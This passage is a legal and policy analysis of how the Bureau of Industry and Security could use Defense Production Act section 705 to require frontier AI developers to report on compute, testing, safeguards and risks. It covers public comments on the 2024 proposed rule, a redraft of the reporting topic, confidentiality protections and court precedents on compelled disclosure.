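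On the narrow reading, section 705 is a power to learn about a company's business. "Books, records, and other writings" most naturally means documents that people can read, and "premises or property" lets officials see factories and equipment. Ball and Frazier argue that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly" into any of the Act's powers. Anyone who receives a copy of the weights can also run the model, so demanding one is comparable to demanding a free aircraft from a manufacturer, rather than just information about the aircraft.

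The rule on certified copies fits the narrow reading better. It lets a company keep its originals if it provides a sworn copy or agrees with the government on their contents. That is a sensible protection for paper ledgers, but it would be useless for weights, because the company wants to avoid handing over a perfect copy and nobody could usefully agree on the contents of a trillion numbers. Congress probably did not have weights in mind, but that alone does not exclude them, since the Act is broadly worded and "property" is a general term.

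The provision on enforcing subpoenas gives the narrow reading some further support, because it lets a court order a person to testify or produce documents but does not mention access to property. The omission does not settle the question, though, because another section lets the government ask a court to enforce compliance with any provision of the Act.

Even if weights are property, the statute's power of "inspection" does not naturally include taking them away, so a demand for a copy would probably fail. Supervised access on the company's own systems is a closer case, because the company would keep control of the weights. The company could still object that typing hundreds of test prompts into a model is an experiment, which goes beyond inspection.

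BIS could avoid much of this argument by asking the company to run particular tests and report the results, though how much new testing it can require is a separate question. The argument matters most for unreleased models and versions without safeguards, because officials can usually buy access to a released model like any other customer. Ball and Frazier report that leading developers already voluntarily let Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models. BIS would need to check those results before claiming that it had to run the model itself.

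### Questions from best to least supported

The ranking below is the author's analysis. No court has ruled on any of these questions, and a specific defense need could move one of them up.

| Rank | Question | Best defense purpose | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Where are your large clusters, and how powerful are they? | Measuring industrial capacity | Detailed site plans |
| 2 | What large training runs do you plan in the next six months? | Making models available to defense suppliers | Code and full training recipes |
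| 3 | How do you prevent tampering during training? | Resisting cyberattack | Complete network diagrams |
| 4 | Which defense suppliers use your model, and for what? | Finding dependence on one supplier | The full customer list |
| 5 | Who holds usable copies of the weights, and who can copy them? | Preparing for hostile use | Questions that serve only export controls |
| 6 | What did your existing tests find about biological weapons and hacking? | Preparing for hostile use | Dangerous transcripts and costly new tests |
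| 7 | Has anyone used your released model to attack critical infrastructure? | Preparing for hostile use | All complaints and conversations |
| 8 | Can your unreleased models reach weights or change training code? | Resisting cyberattack | Every internal use |
| 9 | When will you release your next model, and to whom? | Preparing defenses before release | Any demand to change the plan |
| 10 | When will your competitors develop dangerous capabilities? | Planning defense investments | Mostly speculation |
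| 11 | Will you let officials run an unreleased model on your systems? | Checking reliability and hostile use | May exceed the power to inspect |
| 12 | What activities or risks might concern national security? | None until BIS names a risk | No defined scope |
| 13 | Will you give the government a copy of your weights? | Checking reliability and hostile use | Transfers the product itself |

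## Narrowing the questions: industry's requests and the replies

The public comments on the 2024 proposal show how developers would try to limit a BIS questionnaire. Three trade associations, CCIA, SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, made most of the requests for limits. Hugging Face (2024), which hosts and builds open models, also filed a comment.

None of the three associations disputed BIS's legal authority. CCIA offered its comments in support of BIS's efforts, and SIIA thought BIS's expertise was an important reason for giving it the job. This doesn't mean the associations accepted that authority, but it suggests that their members expected to answer and cared more about what BIS would ask. The Center for AI Policy, which supported the proposal, paid more attention to its legal basis. It urged Congress to authorize the reporting explicitly, which would also have protected the reporting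 from the revocation of Biden's order.

CCIA wanted surveys to be predictable, to ask only for "essential data points", and to use a standard questionnaire written in open consultation. The Chamber said the proposal was not specific enough for companies to carry out. SIIA came closest of the three to asking for a targeted request, because it wanted companies to return only records "narrowly tailored" to the defense concerns BIS had described. It also asked BIS to collect no more data than it needs and to let companies explain their answers.

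### Closing the topic list

None of the associations asked BIS to delete the words "may not be limited to" from the list of topics, but CCIA's standard questionnaire would have had a similar effect, because a company would know the questions before it had to answer them. CCIA also found the definition of a training run unclear and wanted the rule to list activities that companies would not have to report. Mozilla (2024), the organization behind the Firefox browser, found the word "planned" unclear too. It asked whether the word covers a start-up's early idea or a project that nobody has the resources to carry out.

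A closed list lets a company refuse unlisted questions and assign each listed question to a team in advance. Adding a topic would be slower for the agency because it would have to amend the rule, and BIS never finished even the original rule. A list of exclusions carries a different risk. For example, exempting ordinary use of a model would strengthen the argument that attempts generated during reinforcement learning do not count as training.

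CCIA wanted enough flexibility to keep up with new benchmarks and threats, so it was not asking for a permanent list. Encode Justice, a youth movement for safe AI, called the proposal narrow and non-burdensome in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, but valued BIS's freedom to change its questions. It thought that without that freedom, the standards could become obsolete within two or three generations of models.

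METR's redraft of the red-team topic names the four kinds of test from BIS's explanation but introduces them with "including", so companies would know the minimum they had to report and BIS could still ask about other tests. METR also suggested particular benchmarks for the questionnaire, such as a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. Companies can answer with their scores, which BIS can compare.

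Benchmarks become outdated quickly, though. METR expected new benchmarks to replace the ones it suggested, and SIIA warned that companies could game benchmarks. BIS should therefore name them in the questionnaire, which it can revise easily, rather than in the rule.

### Tying each question to a purpose

Stating the purpose of a question probably saves a company more work than any other technique, because the staff then know when they can stop looking. A company asked to describe its employee vetting could send a thick file of personnel policies. If BIS explains that it wants to know how easily a foreign agent could get a job with access to model weights, a few paragraphs may be enough.

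The agency might miss facts it did not know to look for, and stating a very specific purpose could reveal what officials suspect. A general statement, such as "preparing for hostile use", would reveal much less.

SIIA's wording leaves open who decides which records are relevant to national defense. If the company decides, it may leave out an awkward test result that it sincerely considers irrelevant. It would be better for BIS to decide and to state the purpose in the question.

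MIRI (2024), a research nonprofit concerned with AI that might surpass human intelligence, sent BIS a list of suggested questions that shows what a purpose test would remove. The list contains 31 requests by a simple count, about half of them with further parts. The questions about a cluster's power use and long-term electricity contracts fit an industrial study very well. MIRI also suggested asking for details about employees who had recently left, especially those who had seen sensitive information. BIS could justify asking how a company cuts off their access, but would have more trouble justifying a request for details about each person, particularly if Congress passes the bar on sensitive personal information in H.R. 7688.

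MIRI also wanted to know who could shut down a cluster, and how. It cited a fire at a French data center where turning off the electricity took three hours. If defense suppliers depend on a cluster, its operator's emergency plans are a fair subject for a survey. But MIRI's other reason for asking was to help prevent or halt dangerous AI development, which section 705 does not empower BIS to do.

Mozilla suggested questions about training data and about red-team tests for bias, to inform government work on AI's effects on the economy and society. The bias question would fail a purpose test, but the training data question could pass if BIS asked only about tampering.

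The Center for AI Policy suggested that BIS meet regularly with the Defense Department's chief digital and AI office to learn which innovations matter to the military. BIS could then give a question a better purpose by linking it to an actual military need. The Center also wanted BIS's background section to mention critical infrastructure, which BIS had left out when it quoted the Act's definition of national defense.

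### Reporting only what has changed

In its explanation of the proposal, BIS promised that companies could report only what had changed since the January survey. The rule text in the Federal Register does not include this limit and requires companies to answer "all questions" BIS sends. CCIA asked BIS to let companies affirm that a model or cluster was still operating, which would have put a similar limit in the rule itself.

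In the Future of Life Institute's comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) asked BIS to collect more information but proposed a similar structure. Each company's first report would cover all its relevant activities and safeguards up to that date, and later reports would describe changes. The two sides could probably have agreed on this.

The company saves nearly all the work for a cluster that has not changed, but BIS no longer has an up-to-date account in one place. After two years of quarterly reports, BIS would have to piece together a company's current security from one full description and seven updates. A complete restatement once a year would fix that with a moderate amount of work.

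A more serious problem is that knowledge about a model can change even when the model does not. MIRI pointed out that better methods of drawing out a model's abilities could make an existing model a concern. If BIS asked only whether a model had changed, a company could truthfully answer no even if it had just found that the model could help design a weapon. A request to report changes should therefore cover new findings about existing models.

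### Consulting before revisions

CCIA and SIIA wanted BIS to consult industry before revising the questions, and the Chamber asked for meetings with companies likely to be covered. Consultation gives companies time to start keeping the right records and helps BIS catch questions that would produce misleading answers.

SIIA gave a good example of the second benefit. Companies put some safeguards in the model and others in the application built around it, so a form with questions only about the model would make some products look less protected than they are. SIIA also recommended basing questions about dangerous behavior on threat models, or accounts of who might cause harm and how. Officials who do not build AI systems could easily get both points wrong.

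The agency loses time and some independence when it consults companies on draft questions. A company that sees a draft question about alarming results from abandoned tests has months to change how it records them. CCIA wanted BIS to consult especially closely with the companies that would have to report, which BIS estimated at no more than 15. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, instead proposed a larger role for outside evaluators, civil society groups and other public bodies. That process would be slower but less one-sided.

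### Aligning with other regimes

SIIA asked BIS to align its requirements with foreign and international work, including the code of practice then being written under the EU's AI Act. The Center for Data Innovation wanted BIS to follow draft guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which base risk assessment on a model's capabilities. METR wanted BIS to base the reporting of red-team results on the same guidelines. Biden's order had called for tests based on NIST guidance, but BIS did not tie the tests to that guidance in the rule text.

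If every regulator accepts the same tests, a company can run them once. But regulators ask questions for different reasons. A European regulator, for example, has little reason to find out which US defense suppliers depend on a model. Tying a legal duty to draft guidelines would also have let another agency change what companies had to report to BIS.

Letting companies reuse documents seems better than having BIS copy California's questions. A company could, for example, attach the summary it already files with California and answer only the questions that the summary doesn't cover. This would avoid most of the duplicated work without limiting BIS to California's concerns.

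### Reports between the regular notices

Several commenters thought quarterly reports would miss developments between filings. IAPS wanted BIS to request ad hoc reports on rapid breakthroughs. Four other organizations proposed more specific arrangements, and Palisade Research proposed the shortest deadline among them.

| Proposal | What leads to a report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | A significant unanticipated development, such as an unplanned training run above the threshold | One business week, as an example |
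| Chaudhry | Discovery of a dangerous capability that nobody would reasonably have expected from the company's planned work | One week |
| Palisade Research | A major improvement in capability with imminent implications for national defense | Five days |
| Encode Justice | A request from BIS within two weeks of a large training run, or in the two weeks before a public release | None given |

MIRI's example is the easiest to apply, because a company knows when it has decided to start a large run. It would also cover short runs that fall between quarterly notices.

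Chaudhry's trigger depends on what a reasonable person would expect from the company's plans, so a company that openly set out to build a model with strong hacking abilities might not have to report its success within a week. Palisade's version avoids this problem because it depends on what the model can do, but engineers would have to judge which improvements were "major" and which implications were "imminent".

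Encode Justice's windows are the most predictable for companies. Its comment cited news reports that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a model before release and that the team judged the model unsafe after further review. Employees disagreed about the reason. A request in the two weeks before release could have told BIS how short the testing was. But the finding that the model was unsafe was more important, and it came after the launch, probably outside all of Encode's windows. Requiring companies to report such a finding whenever they make it would have worked better.

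### Reports from staff and outsiders

A company might also report inaccurately, or disagree with its own researchers about what a test result means. IAPS therefore proposed a voluntary channel for staff and third parties to report to BIS. Chaudhry and Palisade Research proposed a similar channel for employees. Palisade also wanted companies to be required to affirm that their nondisclosure agreements did not stop anyone from using the channel.

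BIS can read what people choose to send it without relying on section 705. Palisade also wanted to prohibit companies from retaliating against employees who reported, which would be harder to justify under a power to collect information. Palisade anticipated some difficulty and said an anonymous channel would still be valuable without that protection.

Palisade goes further and proposes quarterly interviews. BIS would choose employees from several teams on a company's roster and ask them about the company's models, their concerns and what they expected to happen next. Section 705 allows sworn testimony, but regular interviews are much more intrusive than a questionnaire. They would be easier to justify after BIS had found a specific contradiction in a company's answers.

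A voluntary reporting channel makes a narrow questionnaire safer. The company has to answer only the listed questions, but an engineer who notices something they don't cover can still tell BIS.

Chaudhry's proposal for anonymized profiles of red-team evaluators is also worth the effort it would require. Companies would report each evaluator's field, experience and financial ties. A finding that a model offers no help with a biological weapon means much less if nobody on the team knew biology.

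### Risks that nobody has listed

The main disagreement is about what BIS should do when it does not yet know what to ask. A closed list of questions leaves out risks that nobody has named, but an open list has no limit, and SIIA warned that the volume of data could make the information less valuable to BIS.

SIIA's warning is mainly an argument for short answers, because the number of questions alone would probably not overwhelm the agency. If BIS put all 31 of MIRI's requests to 15 companies every quarter, it would receive 1,860 answers a year. A small team could read that many short answers, but not that many boxes of records, or all the raw data from every red-team exercise, which Chaudhry wanted companies to submit if they could.

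SIIA also wanted more open-ended answers, which would be more accurate but longer and harder to compare. BIS could ask for a fixed answer with an optional explanation. Palisade Research suggested a short summary of the most important defense information, written for non-experts. This would help officials decide what to read in full.

Two events from 2026 show what different lists of questions would have revealed. In the first, the UK AI Security Institute found that the Mythos model could complete a 32-step network attack. A questionnaire limited to METR's 2024 hacking benchmarks could have shown that the model was very good at separate challenges without showing that it could complete a long attack.

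An equally narrow question about the most difficult network attack the model had completed in any test would have revealed this. The question would have to cover tests by outsiders, because the finding Ball and Frazier cite came from a government institute. BIS's proposed text was broad enough to allow that question, but BIS staff would still have had to think of it.

The other event is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over terms of use. None of the first three topics in BIS's list clearly covers such terms. The "other information" topic might not either, because a contract term is not a fact about a model's reliability and is not obviously a national security "risk".

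BIS's first justification was to make sure that defense suppliers could get these models, so a closed list based on its four justifications would naturally have included a question about terms of use. The Defense Department already knew Anthropic's terms from its contract, so the omission would have mattered more for a developer with no military contract.

These are only two cases, but in both a short list of well-chosen questions would have worked better than a vague invitation to report risks. The best arrangement is probably a closed questionnaire in each round, a regular process for revising it, and a limited way to handle urgent matters.

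### Redrafting the "other information" topic

A targeted version of the fourth topic might read as follows. The wording is illustrative and does not come from any of the filings.

> (iv) Failures, misuse and newly found capabilities of dual-use foundation models.
>
> (A) Purpose. BIS will use the answers to judge where defense suppliers can rely on a model and whether to recommend spending under the Act to counter its hostile use.
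>
> (B) Facts. The company must report: (1) any failure it knows disrupted the work of a defense supplier or a critical infrastructure operator; (2) any serious case in which someone bypassed its safeguards to get help with a weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure; and (3) any other capability that led it to delay or restrict the use of a model because of possible harm to national defense.
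>
> (C) Period. The answers must cover the six months before BIS sends the questions, including new findings about older models.
>
> (D) Format. The company must give the date, the facts, its evidence and its response, in no more than one page per case. It may attach a report it has filed with another agency. BIS may request underlying records only if it identifies them and gives a reason.
>
> (E) Urgent additions. The company must notify BIS within five business days after it confirms a case under (B)(2) or (B)(3). BIS may add a question between regular reports if a senior official states in writing the question's defense purpose and why it cannot wait. The question expires after six months unless BIS adds it to the standard questionnaire after consultation.

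Part (B)(3) is meant to identify risks that nobody has named. It treats the company's own precautions as a sign of such a risk, so BIS does not have to predict what the capability will be.

A company could object that the word "knows" gives it less protection than it seems to. The 2024 proposal borrowed its definition of knowledge from the export control rules, which count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. A developer that sells through a cloud company may have only a rough idea of who its customers are, and would worry that officials would later decide it should have known that one was a defense supplier.

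The company would also dislike part (E), because a senior official can write a plausible reason for almost any question. The expiry date limits how long each question lasts but does not stop BIS from sending ten at once. A cap of two or three urgent questions in any six months would help, although BIS might then reach the cap just before a real emergency.

The redraft leaves out the capability forecasts that Palisade Research wanted. Those who want broader reporting could object that BIS would therefore learn about a danger only after someone had found it. Chaudhry could add that a one-page account makes it easy to omit the anomalous results that matter most. BIS can ask for the underlying records, but only if it knows they exist.

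The five-day deadline also gives companies a reason to delay, because it starts only when the company "confirms" a case. Starting it at the first credible evidence and letting the company label its notice as preliminary would mostly solve this, though BIS would receive some false alarms.

The worst flaw is in part (B)(3), which requires a company to report a capability only if it acted on the finding. A company that releases the model without taking any precautions therefore doesn't have to tell BIS about the capability, though it would have to if it had delayed the release. BIS could extend the duty to any capability for which the company's staff recommended a precaution, whether or not managers agreed. Managers might then discourage staff from putting such recommendations in writing, which is another reason to let employees report to BIS directly.

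## Answering or contesting a demand

A developer that receives a BIS questionnaire has to work on its answers while deciding whether to object to any questions. It should raise any objections with the agency early, because courts expect a company to ask the agency for changes before complaining to a judge.

### Asking BIS for changes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out its survey rules in part 702, *Industrial Base Surveys*. Each survey comes with a letter describing its main objectives, how the results will help the government, and how BIS will protect the answers. The developer can check each question against those objectives. If the letter describes a study of computing capacity but one question is about biological red-team tests, the developer should ask BIS to explain the connection.

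A company may formally request an exemption under Part 702. BIS may excuse a company that has no physical presence in the United States, has no direct or indirect association with the technology, closed more than a year ago, or has been in business for less than a year. It may also excuse a company if answering would be impractical or take too much time. A leading developer would rarely qualify, although a well-funded new laboratory could acquire a large cluster within its first year and request an exemption based on its age.

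A company can also request more time. BIS generally grants no more than two weeks, but the company can ask again. BIS considers whether the company is making reasonable progress and whether the delay would hold up the study. The deadline still applies while a request is pending, so the company has to keep preparing its answers.

This provision covers any request for information under part 702, which would have included the 2024 proposed rule. A company could therefore have used the provision to ask for more time to answer BIS's main questions, even though the rule offered extensions only for clarifying questions. BIS might have replied that the rule's specific deadlines overrode the general provision.

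Part 702 has no procedure for narrowing a question and no appeal to a more senior official. The company can still ask the contact named in the letter to narrow a question, and BIS is more likely to agree if the company offers something useful instead. For example, if BIS asks for every red-team record from the past year, the company could offer a table of its biological and hacking tests, with scores and a page on each serious finding. It should get BIS's agreement before sending the substitute, because under part 702 an answer that gives only totals is noncompliant if BIS asked for specific information.

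BIS's rules also discourage companies from sending more information than BIS requests. In the rules' example, a company asked to list the customers who order a particular widget should not send its whole customer list. A developer asked which of its customers are defense suppliers can therefore leave out the others without asking permission.

The ban on duplicate requests gives developers limited protection. BIS explained in the 2015 Federal Register notice creating part 702 that a survey may ask for information another agency already has if that information is not available to BIS. A developer that has given test results to another agency should therefore tell BIS which agency has them and offer to consent to their transfer. If that agency agrees, BIS would have much less reason to demand them from the developer.

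A confidentiality agreement with a customer or supplier does not excuse a company from answering, because part 702 gives the survey priority over private contracts. The DPA's section on liability for complying with invalid regulations also generally protects a company from damages for following a rule or order under the Act, even if a court later strikes it down. A cloud provider that reveals a customer's cluster in a required answer should have a good defense if the customer sues.

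### Keeping the answers confidential

Section 705(d) of the DPA bars officials from publishing or disclosing information obtained under section 705 if the president deems it confidential or the company requests confidential treatment. Under section 702.3 of BIS's rules, BIS deems all survey answers confidential, so the company does not have to ask. It should still ask, because the statute would protect the information it had requested confidential treatment for even if a later administration changed BIS's general policy.

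In these rules, the label "confidential" limits disclosure. It is not a government secrecy classification, so it does not automatically bring the storage and clearance requirements that apply to classified documents.

The statute makes an exception when withholding the information would be "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Commerce's Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS, now holds the president's power to make that decision. If a developer reported that its model had found a serious flaw in the software that controls water plants, the Under Secretary could decide to warn the plants' operators, even if the warning revealed something about the model.

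The exception is narrower than a general public interest test, so voters' curiosity about a model's dangers would not be enough to justify release. But neither section 705(d) nor part 702 requires BIS to notify the company before releasing its information, or to limit the release to what the defense interest requires. Before sending its most sensitive answers, a developer could ask BIS to promise both in writing.

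#### Freedom of information requests

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. That statute must leave the agency no discretion, set particular criteria for withholding, or identify particular types of information to withhold. Section 705(d) probably qualifies, because BIS must withhold a confidential answer unless the Under Secretary makes the national defense finding. A requester could argue that the power to make that finding gives BIS too much discretion, but the finding has to meet a stated criterion.

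Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer's unpublished training plans should easily meet that standard, but a test score already published on its website would not.

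CCIA asked BIS to state in the 2024 rule that companies' reports would be exempt from FOIA, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether they would be. A clear statement would reassure companies but have little legal effect. Exemption 3 applies only when a statute protects the information, and an agency cannot create that protection by regulation, so only Congress could remove the remaining doubt.

#### Sharing with other agencies

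It is less clear whether section 705(d) stops BIS from sharing answers with another agency. According to the U.S. Code notes, a paragraph added in 1953 protected information obtained by the Office of Price Stabilization, which ran price controls during the Korean War. It expressly barred disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress repealed the paragraph in 1992, long after price controls had ended.

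The remaining text has no such express prohibition. BIS could argue that Congress knew how to prohibit sharing between agencies and did not do so for ordinary surveys. A company could respond that giving a document to another department is still "disclosing" it. BIS probably has the better argument, particularly when the other agency requested the survey and needs the results.

BIS tells survey recipients that their individual answers will not affect their eligibility for government funding. It makes no similar promise about export controls, which matter more to most AI developers. If BIS obtains an answer for a valid defense purpose, it might also use it to write export controls. In the 1950 *Morton Salt* case, the Supreme Court refused to stop the Federal Trade Commission from using information it could lawfully obtain for one part of its work in another part.

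Congress could limit sharing by enacting a provision like the repealed paragraph. Until it does, a developer can ask BIS which agencies will receive its answers and whether they will get the full text or a summary.

### The danger of a leak

BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register that the information it wanted under its proposed 2024 rule was "extremely sensitive", and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The proposal still had companies email their quarterly notices. BIS would have specified later how to send their detailed answers.

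SIIA thought email was a poor way to send sensitive information about AI models. It described the practice of encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately. Anyone who broke into the recipient's inbox would find both. SIIA suggested a secure portal, possibly modeled on one the government's cybersecurity agency uses to collect statements about software security. It also wanted BIS to keep the answers in an isolated system, with careful access controls and limits on copying data out.

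CCIA also asked BIS to provide a more secure channel than email and to publish its security protocols. These requests seem reasonable and fairly easy to satisfy, since BIS already runs its ordinary surveys on an electronic system. A competitor or foreign government could learn from a notice that a company plans a large training run, though such a notice is much less dangerous than a description of how to steal the company's model weights.

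The law does little to prevent theft of a developer's answers. An official who willfully discloses an answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. An official who carelessly lets a hacker into the system does not commit that offense, and the penalty is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence officer. The higher fine in H.R. 7688 would make little difference.

Confidentiality gives BIS a good argument for asking broader questions than it could if it published the answers. A company that objects to revealing its next training run to competitors has a weaker objection to telling BIS alone. Confidentiality also makes candid answers more likely. For example, a developer might admit that a safeguard failed if it did not expect the failure to become public.

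The risk of a leak is a reason for BIS to ask narrower questions, because it can leak only the information it has collected. BIS would also hold several developers' answers in one place, so a single break-in could reveal all of them. This argument is strongest for information most useful to an attacker, such as unfixed vulnerabilities, complete network plans and transcripts with instructions for making a weapon. It is weaker for a company's total computing capacity, which is commercially valuable but would not help anyone break in.

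A sensible compromise is to let BIS ask about many subjects but collect dangerous details only when it needs them. Officials could also read those details at the company's offices. There is a precedent from the 1950s, when a court enforcing a section 705 subpoena let officials inspect a car dealer's records on its premises but did not authorize microfilming.

### Refusing to answer

If a company does not submit a complete answer, BIS can return the form for correction or issue a subpoena. If the company disobeys the subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance. A company that disobeys the court's order can be held in contempt. The attorney general supervises all litigation under the Act, so BIS would have to persuade the Justice Department to bring the case.

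The subpoena power covers testimony and documents, but a completed questionnaire is a new document that the company has to write. A company could therefore argue that a subpoena can't compel it to complete one. This argument might delay matters, but the company would probably lose. Part 702 is written as if a court can order the company to complete the questionnaire, and the government could support that reading with the Act's general enforcement power in section 706, which would cover the duty to provide reports.

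Refusal can also be a crime, even before BIS issues a subpoena. A person who willfully fails to answer a survey faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A general federal sentencing law probably raises the maximum fine for a company to $200,000. Even that is a small sum for a frontier developer, but a conviction could damage its reputation and its government business. Only an individual could go to prison, such as an executive who knowingly ordered the refusal.

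The word "willfully" gives some protection to a company that acts in good faith. Prosecutors would have trouble showing a willful failure if the company had answered most questions on time and promptly explained its legal objection to the rest. A company that ignored the survey would be in a much worse position. Being wrong about the law is not a reliable defense, though, and a letter from the company's lawyers may not remove the risk.

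Rozenshtein cites Charlie Bullock's view that an AI company would most likely respond to a formal DPA order by complying under protest and immediately seeking a temporary restraining order. Bullock was discussing the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over a possible production order. This approach suits a questionnaire less well, because a company cannot take back a secret after telling the government. The company would usually do better to answer the questions it accepts, object to the others before the deadline, and ask BIS to suspend those questions while they negotiate. If BIS refuses, the company has to choose between answering and risking enforcement.

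### The *Morton Salt* test

Courts usually judge an agency's demand for information under *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), a U.S. Supreme Court decision. In that case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered salt producers to file detailed reports showing that they still complied with an earlier court decree about their pricing. Two companies refused, arguing that the FTC had no authority to require the reports.

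The Court ruled for the FTC, holding that a demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The FTC did not need evidence that the companies had broken the law. The Court compared the agency's power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate just to make sure that nobody has broken the law.

Suppose BIS asks a developer, "How many people can copy the full weights of your largest model without anyone else's approval?" If section 705 covers AI developers, BIS can justify the question as preparation for hostile use. The question is definite, because the answer is a number the company can check. It is also relevant, because each person with that access is a possible route for theft. The company would probably have to answer.

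Now suppose BIS asks the company to "describe any activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", wording that closely follows the last topic in the 2024 proposal. The demand could be too indefinite, and its reference to "national security" instead of "national defense" casts doubt on BIS's authority to make it. A judge would also struggle to assess relevance, because BIS has not named a subject the answer could be relevant to.

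The company has a strong objection to the second question, but raising it might only lead to a clearer question. BIS could tell the judge that it wanted to know about attempts to use the model against critical infrastructure, and the judge could order the company to answer that. The vague wording would matter more in a criminal case, where prosecutors would have to prove that the company willfully failed to give an answer that it knew BIS required.

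#### What else the opinion means for AI developers

The salt companies also argued that the FTC had never used its power this way. The Court replied that an agency keeps a power even if it hasn't used it, so BIS would not lose a case simply because a survey of red-team results is new. But the Court added that an agency can't gain a power it lacks just because nobody challenges its use. BIS therefore can't rely much on companies having answered its January 2024 survey.

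One salt company warned that if it lost, the FTC could make car companies file actual cars with their reports. The Court said that the limits on reports would stop the FTC well short of that. A developer could usefully cite this passage against a demand for a copy of its model weights, because the weights are the product itself. The passage is less useful against a demand for test results, which are an ordinary subject for a report.

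A developer could also try to distinguish the case. The Court emphasized that "law-enforcing agencies" may check whether companies are obeying the law, but a BIS survey studies an industry and does not look for violations. The distinction is fair but probably does not defeat a survey, because Congress expressly authorized industry studies under section 705. It might still lead a judge to examine more closely whether a particular question belongs in such a study.

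The salt companies made the mistake of challenging only the FTC's authority, without asking the agency to narrow or clarify the order. The Court refused to consider whether complying would be too burdensome because the companies had not made that request and had offered only assertions about cost. A developer should therefore raise its objections to scope and cost with BIS, even if it believes BIS has no authority, and support them with evidence, such as how many records a question covers, which engineers would have to review them, and how many hours that would take.

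### Rulings on section 705 itself

The few court rulings on demands under section 705 mostly come from the early 1950s, when the Office of Price Stabilization used that section to check whether businesses were charging more than the legal maximum. The government won the three cases discussed here, although judges adjusted the demand in two of them.

In 1952, the federal district court for the Western District of New York ordered a company to produce its sales invoices from December 1950 onward (*In re Bleichfeld Bag & Burlap Co*). The company had called the officials' demand a fishing expedition and argued that they could get the information from others in the trade. The judge upheld section 705 and accepted an official's statement that no government agency had adequate data. He also noted that only the company had a complete record of its own sales.

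An AI developer might do better on that point if it had already given the same test results to another agency, because it could show the judge a copy of that submission. It would not help to show that a competitor, a customer or an independent tester had the results.

The most useful ruling is the Ninth Circuit's *Westside Ford, Inc. v. United States* (1953). After examining a Seattle car dealer's records for about ten days, officials suggested microfilming them, and the dealer refused any further inspection. The officials then subpoenaed its records of all new car sales over about 15 months, and the trial court ordered the dealer to let them inspect and copy listed records at its premises. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order.

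The dealer argued that the officials had not properly defined the scope and purpose of their investigation, as section 705(a) requires. Their definition covered essentially every price rule for new cars and every new car sale. The court accepted it because the rules were complex and the officials could not know in advance how a dealer might have evaded them. It also held that the officials did not have to give the dealer a copy of the definition. The court reasoned that the requirement was meant to restrain officials by making a responsible person state the purpose of each investigation.

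This ruling weakens the argument that section 705(a) entitles a developer to a targeted request. BIS could say it faces the same difficulty as the price officials, since nobody knows in advance every way a model might be dangerous. But the price officials were checking compliance with specific rules, and their subpoena named the kind of records they wanted. A request for information about any risk of national security concern has neither limit. BIS's current rules also require more than the court did, because a company receives a letter describing the survey's objectives.

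The Ninth Circuit took a broad view of relevance too. The dealer had a plausible argument that its repair costs were irrelevant to the price limits, but the court declined to decide the question before the officials had the facts. If an AI developer argued that a particular test had no bearing on defense, a judge might similarly order it to hand over the result first and leave the disagreement for later. The Ninth Circuit also held that inconvenience or harassment did not justify refusing to enforce a lawful subpoena.

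But judges can narrow a demand. The Ninth Circuit noted that courts often modified overly broad subpoenas and then enforced them. It saw no point in making officials start again with a new subpoena that matched the court's order. A developer that successfully objects to a demand's breadth may therefore save some work but still face the inquiry.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Wockner v. United States* (1954), another Seattle dealer raised many of the same objections to an inspection and lost. The trial judge had responded to the dealer's complaints by specifying the records in more detail. The appeals court rejected the dealer's Fifth Amendment self-incrimination argument because price regulations required the dealer to keep most of the records. Corporations have no right against self-incrimination in any case, but an engineer called to testify could still invoke it personally.

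These cases support the government, but the businesses in them were subject to price controls under the same Act, and officials were checking whether they had complied. AI developers have no comparable duty under the DPA to make their models safe. None of the three rulings concerns a study of an industry, and all came long before Congress added the sentence on such studies in 2003. The U.S. Supreme Court also mentioned section 705 in a 1954 wage-control case, but only as one source of the president's power to delegate enforcement.

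It is unclear whether any AI developer has fought a section 705 demand in court. Rozenshtein's February 2026 article discusses the Biden administration's reporting requirements without mentioning such a lawsuit, and BIS reported in 2024 that it had collected information through its January survey. This suggests that developers generally answered, but a company could have resolved an objection privately.

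### Free speech and trade secrets

A developer might argue that a compulsory questionnaire violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. This argument is usually stronger when the government makes a company publish a statement than when it makes the company give facts to an agency in confidence. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected an investment firm's objection to disclosing its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The court held that the firm's objection to publication was premature.

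The wording of a question can affect a company's grounds for contesting it. A company asked how many chips it owns has to state a fact, but one asked which national security dangers its model presents may have to express a disputed opinion. Rozenshtein discusses a First Amendment objection to forcing Anthropic to retrain its model without safeguards, but retraining would change what the model produces, whereas answering a questionnaire would not.

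A First Amendment objection can succeed even if the agency would keep the answers confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors, even though the state was supposed to keep the names private. The Court was concerned that the rule could discourage people from supporting a cause. A question about the size of a training run would not raise a similar problem, but a demand for the names of employees who had joined a campaign against military AI might.

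The government can require a company to disclose trade secrets, so their secrecy is mainly a reason to ask a court to restrict how they are disclosed. The court could limit who sees a training method, for example, or let officials inspect it only at the company's offices. If BIS later published the method, the company might claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without paying for it.

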